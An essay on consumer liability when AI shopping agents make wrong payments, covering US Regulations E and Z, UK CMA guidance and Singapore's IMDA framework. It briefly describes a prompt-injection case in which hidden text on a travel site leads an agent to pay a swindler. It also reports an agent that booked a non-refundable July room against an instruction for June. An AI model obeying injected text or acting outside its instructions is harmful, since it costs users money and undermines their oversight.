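Regulation E, the main rule for debit cards and bank accounts, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if another person made it without actual authority and the consumer gained nothing from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary gives the example of a family member who exceeds the authority the consumer granted, in which case the consumer bears the whole loss.

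An AI agent isn't a "person" under Regulation E, which uses the word for human beings and organisations. A bank could therefore argue that the agent is a tool and the man made the payment himself, or that the company running the agent is the person he gave access to. He would probably lose on either argument. No rule written for AI agents settles the matter.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Here, too, use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who connects a card to an agent and asks it to book a hotel has probably given it enough authority for the charge to count as authorised. The table shows how the result changes with the cause of the loss.

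| What went wrong | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent booked July instead of June | The user probably bears the loss | The user probably bears the loss |
| A thief stole the card number and booked a room | The bank bears most or all of it if the user reports it in time | The user owes at most $50 |
| The agent went on paying after the user told the bank to stop it | The bank should bear the later payments | The card issuer should bear the later payments |
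| The hotel had no room for the guest | Regulation E doesn't help, though the card network's own rules may | The user can dispute the charge |

The third row is hard to use in practice. If the agent and its user pay with the same card number, the bank can't tell their payments apart, and the user may have to cancel the card to stop the agent's payments. Giving the agent a separate card makes its payments easy to block.

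Prompt injection falls between the first two rows. Suppose hidden text on a travel site causes the agent to pay a swindler for a room that doesn't exist. The user never agreed to the payment, but the swindler didn't take over the account either, because the agent sent the money with access the user had given it. A credit card user could at least claim that the room was never provided. Annica Benning's swimsuit had less protection than any of these purchases, since store credit probably falls outside both regulations.

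Payment companies can promise more than the law requires. A user should check whether cover from American Express, Stripe's Link (Muse's payment service) or any other company includes an agent's mistakes before relying on it. Neither fraud cover nor cover for undelivered goods would pay for the July room, because the hotel is ready to provide what the agent bought.

### What British and Singaporean regulators advise

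The UK has no law specifically about consumer agents, but its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies existing consumer law to them. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

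If the hotel's own chatbot had told the man that the room was refundable, the hotel would be responsible for that statement, but this agent worked for him. The nearest example in the guidance is a deal-comparison service whose agent looks for offers on a customer's behalf. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched and to return results that match the customer's criteria, and a room in the wrong month doesn't match them.

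The CMA also advises businesses to have a human actively check that the agent is making correct decisions. Experienced staff should regularly review what the agent does, so here the human in the loop is an employee rather than the customer. Regular review would catch an agent that often confused months, though probably too late to help the man in Lisbon.

The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) comes closest to his problem. It describes a hypothetical personal agent that shops, switches energy suppliers and cancels subscriptions. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation before high-risk actions, audit logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. A non-refundable payment seems to need confirmation, and booking for July was outside his instructions. But the CMA calls these safeguards illustrative, so he couldn't enforce them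 in court. He would have a better argument under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more technical advice to organisations that deploy agents, including those that offer them to the public. Now in version 1.5, it recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments, sent messages and permanent deletion. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. If the supervisor is unreachable, the agent should refuse the action by default.

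Under these rules, the agent would have stopped before paying for the hotel. If the man was on a flight, it would have waited, and he might have lost a cheap room but not $400. IMDA advises against showing people long logs, so the request he found when he landed should have been short and made the risk plain. A request that read "Non-refundable, 12 and 13 July, $400" would have given him a good chance of noticing the mistake.

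Other parts of the framework expect too much of people. IMDA says organisations could ask users to double-check all information an agent provides. In the last Magentic-UI study, people whose only job was to check answers caught about half of the wrong ones, so makers shouldn't rely much on such a request. IMDA also warns about automation bias and suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, as Claude Code's approvals illustrate. Planting errors to see whether people catch them would be a better test.

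The framework also gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the programmer has already approved that kind of command. Similarly, a booking agent that a user has allowed to book refundable rooms could ask again before booking a nonrefundable one.

### Should the maker or the user pay?

Passi and Singh argue for sharing responsibility for oversight, but someone still has to bear the loss when a $400 booking is wrong. The argument for holding the maker liable starts with how little time a user can reasonably spend checking. Suppose an agent has a million users, each makes one $400 booking a month, and one booking in a thousand is wrong. Each user can expect to lose 40 cents a month. If users catch half of the mistakes, checking a booking saves 20 cents on average, which is worth 36 seconds of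 their time at $20 an hour. The Magentic-UI participants took several minutes to review an answer.

Across all the maker's users, the same errors add up to $400,000 a month. If the maker had to cover these losses, a repair that halved the error rate would save it $2.4 million a year, and every user would benefit. Makers also have the logs and can test an update before releasing it. They can spread the cost of rare mistakes over all subscriptions, which would add 40 cents a month to each bill instead of leaving the affected users to lose $400 each.

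However, only the user knows what they want. If the man had written "book something in Lisbon in early summer", a room in July might have been a reasonable choice. A maker that had to refund every disappointing booking would also have to pay when users changed their plans, and some users would wrongly blame the agent.

Strict liability could also make agents worse. Claude in Chrome already leaves every purchase to the user, and other makers might have their agents do the same. They might also add a confirmation before each step so they could later say that the user had agreed. Users would then have more requests to answer and still bear the loss. Some open-source agents have no company that could pay damages, and their volunteers might stop publishing software if one bad booking could lead to a lawsuit.

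The evidence favours making the maker pay when an agent breaks a clear instruction, and leaving the loss with the user when the instruction allowed what the agent did. The man clearly asked for a June booking with free cancellation, so the maker should refund him. If the agent asked him to approve the booking, his approval should shift the loss to him only if the request showed the facts that mattered. He should bear at least part of the loss if he tapped "yes" on a request that clearly displayed "July" and "non-refundable", but not if it said "Your Lisbon hotel is ready to book".

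This division works only if both sides can prove what happened. The maker usually has the full record, but the man may have only a hotel receipt. So when the agent pays, it should email him his original instruction, the booking terms and whatever he approved. The email would also give him a chance to notice the wrong month while the hotel might still agree to change the dates.
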